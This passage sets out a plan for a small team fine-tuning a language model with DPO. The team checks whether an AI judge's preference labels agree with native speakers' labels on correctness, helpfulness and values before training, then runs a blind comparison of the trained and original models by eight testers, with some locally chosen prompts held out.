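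The check has to come before training so that its result can change the data. If the judge's labels match the speakers' on correctness and helpfulness but not on values, the team can keep the judge's labels for the first two and drop the pairs where the preference depends on values. The student would then keep most of its existing lean on those subjects, but DPO would not exaggerate it. The team could instead train a probe on the speakers' labels, but collecting 500 labels would take 25 to 33 hours and leave little time for anything else, so this option makes more sense for a team with two or three weeks.

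Eight testers who took no part in the labelling would then compare answers from the trained and original models, without knowing which is which. They would judge wording, usefulness and fit with local values separately, which may slow them down. With only 240 to 320 comparisons, the team could miss a modest improvement. The team should keep some of the locally chosen prompts out of the training data for this test.
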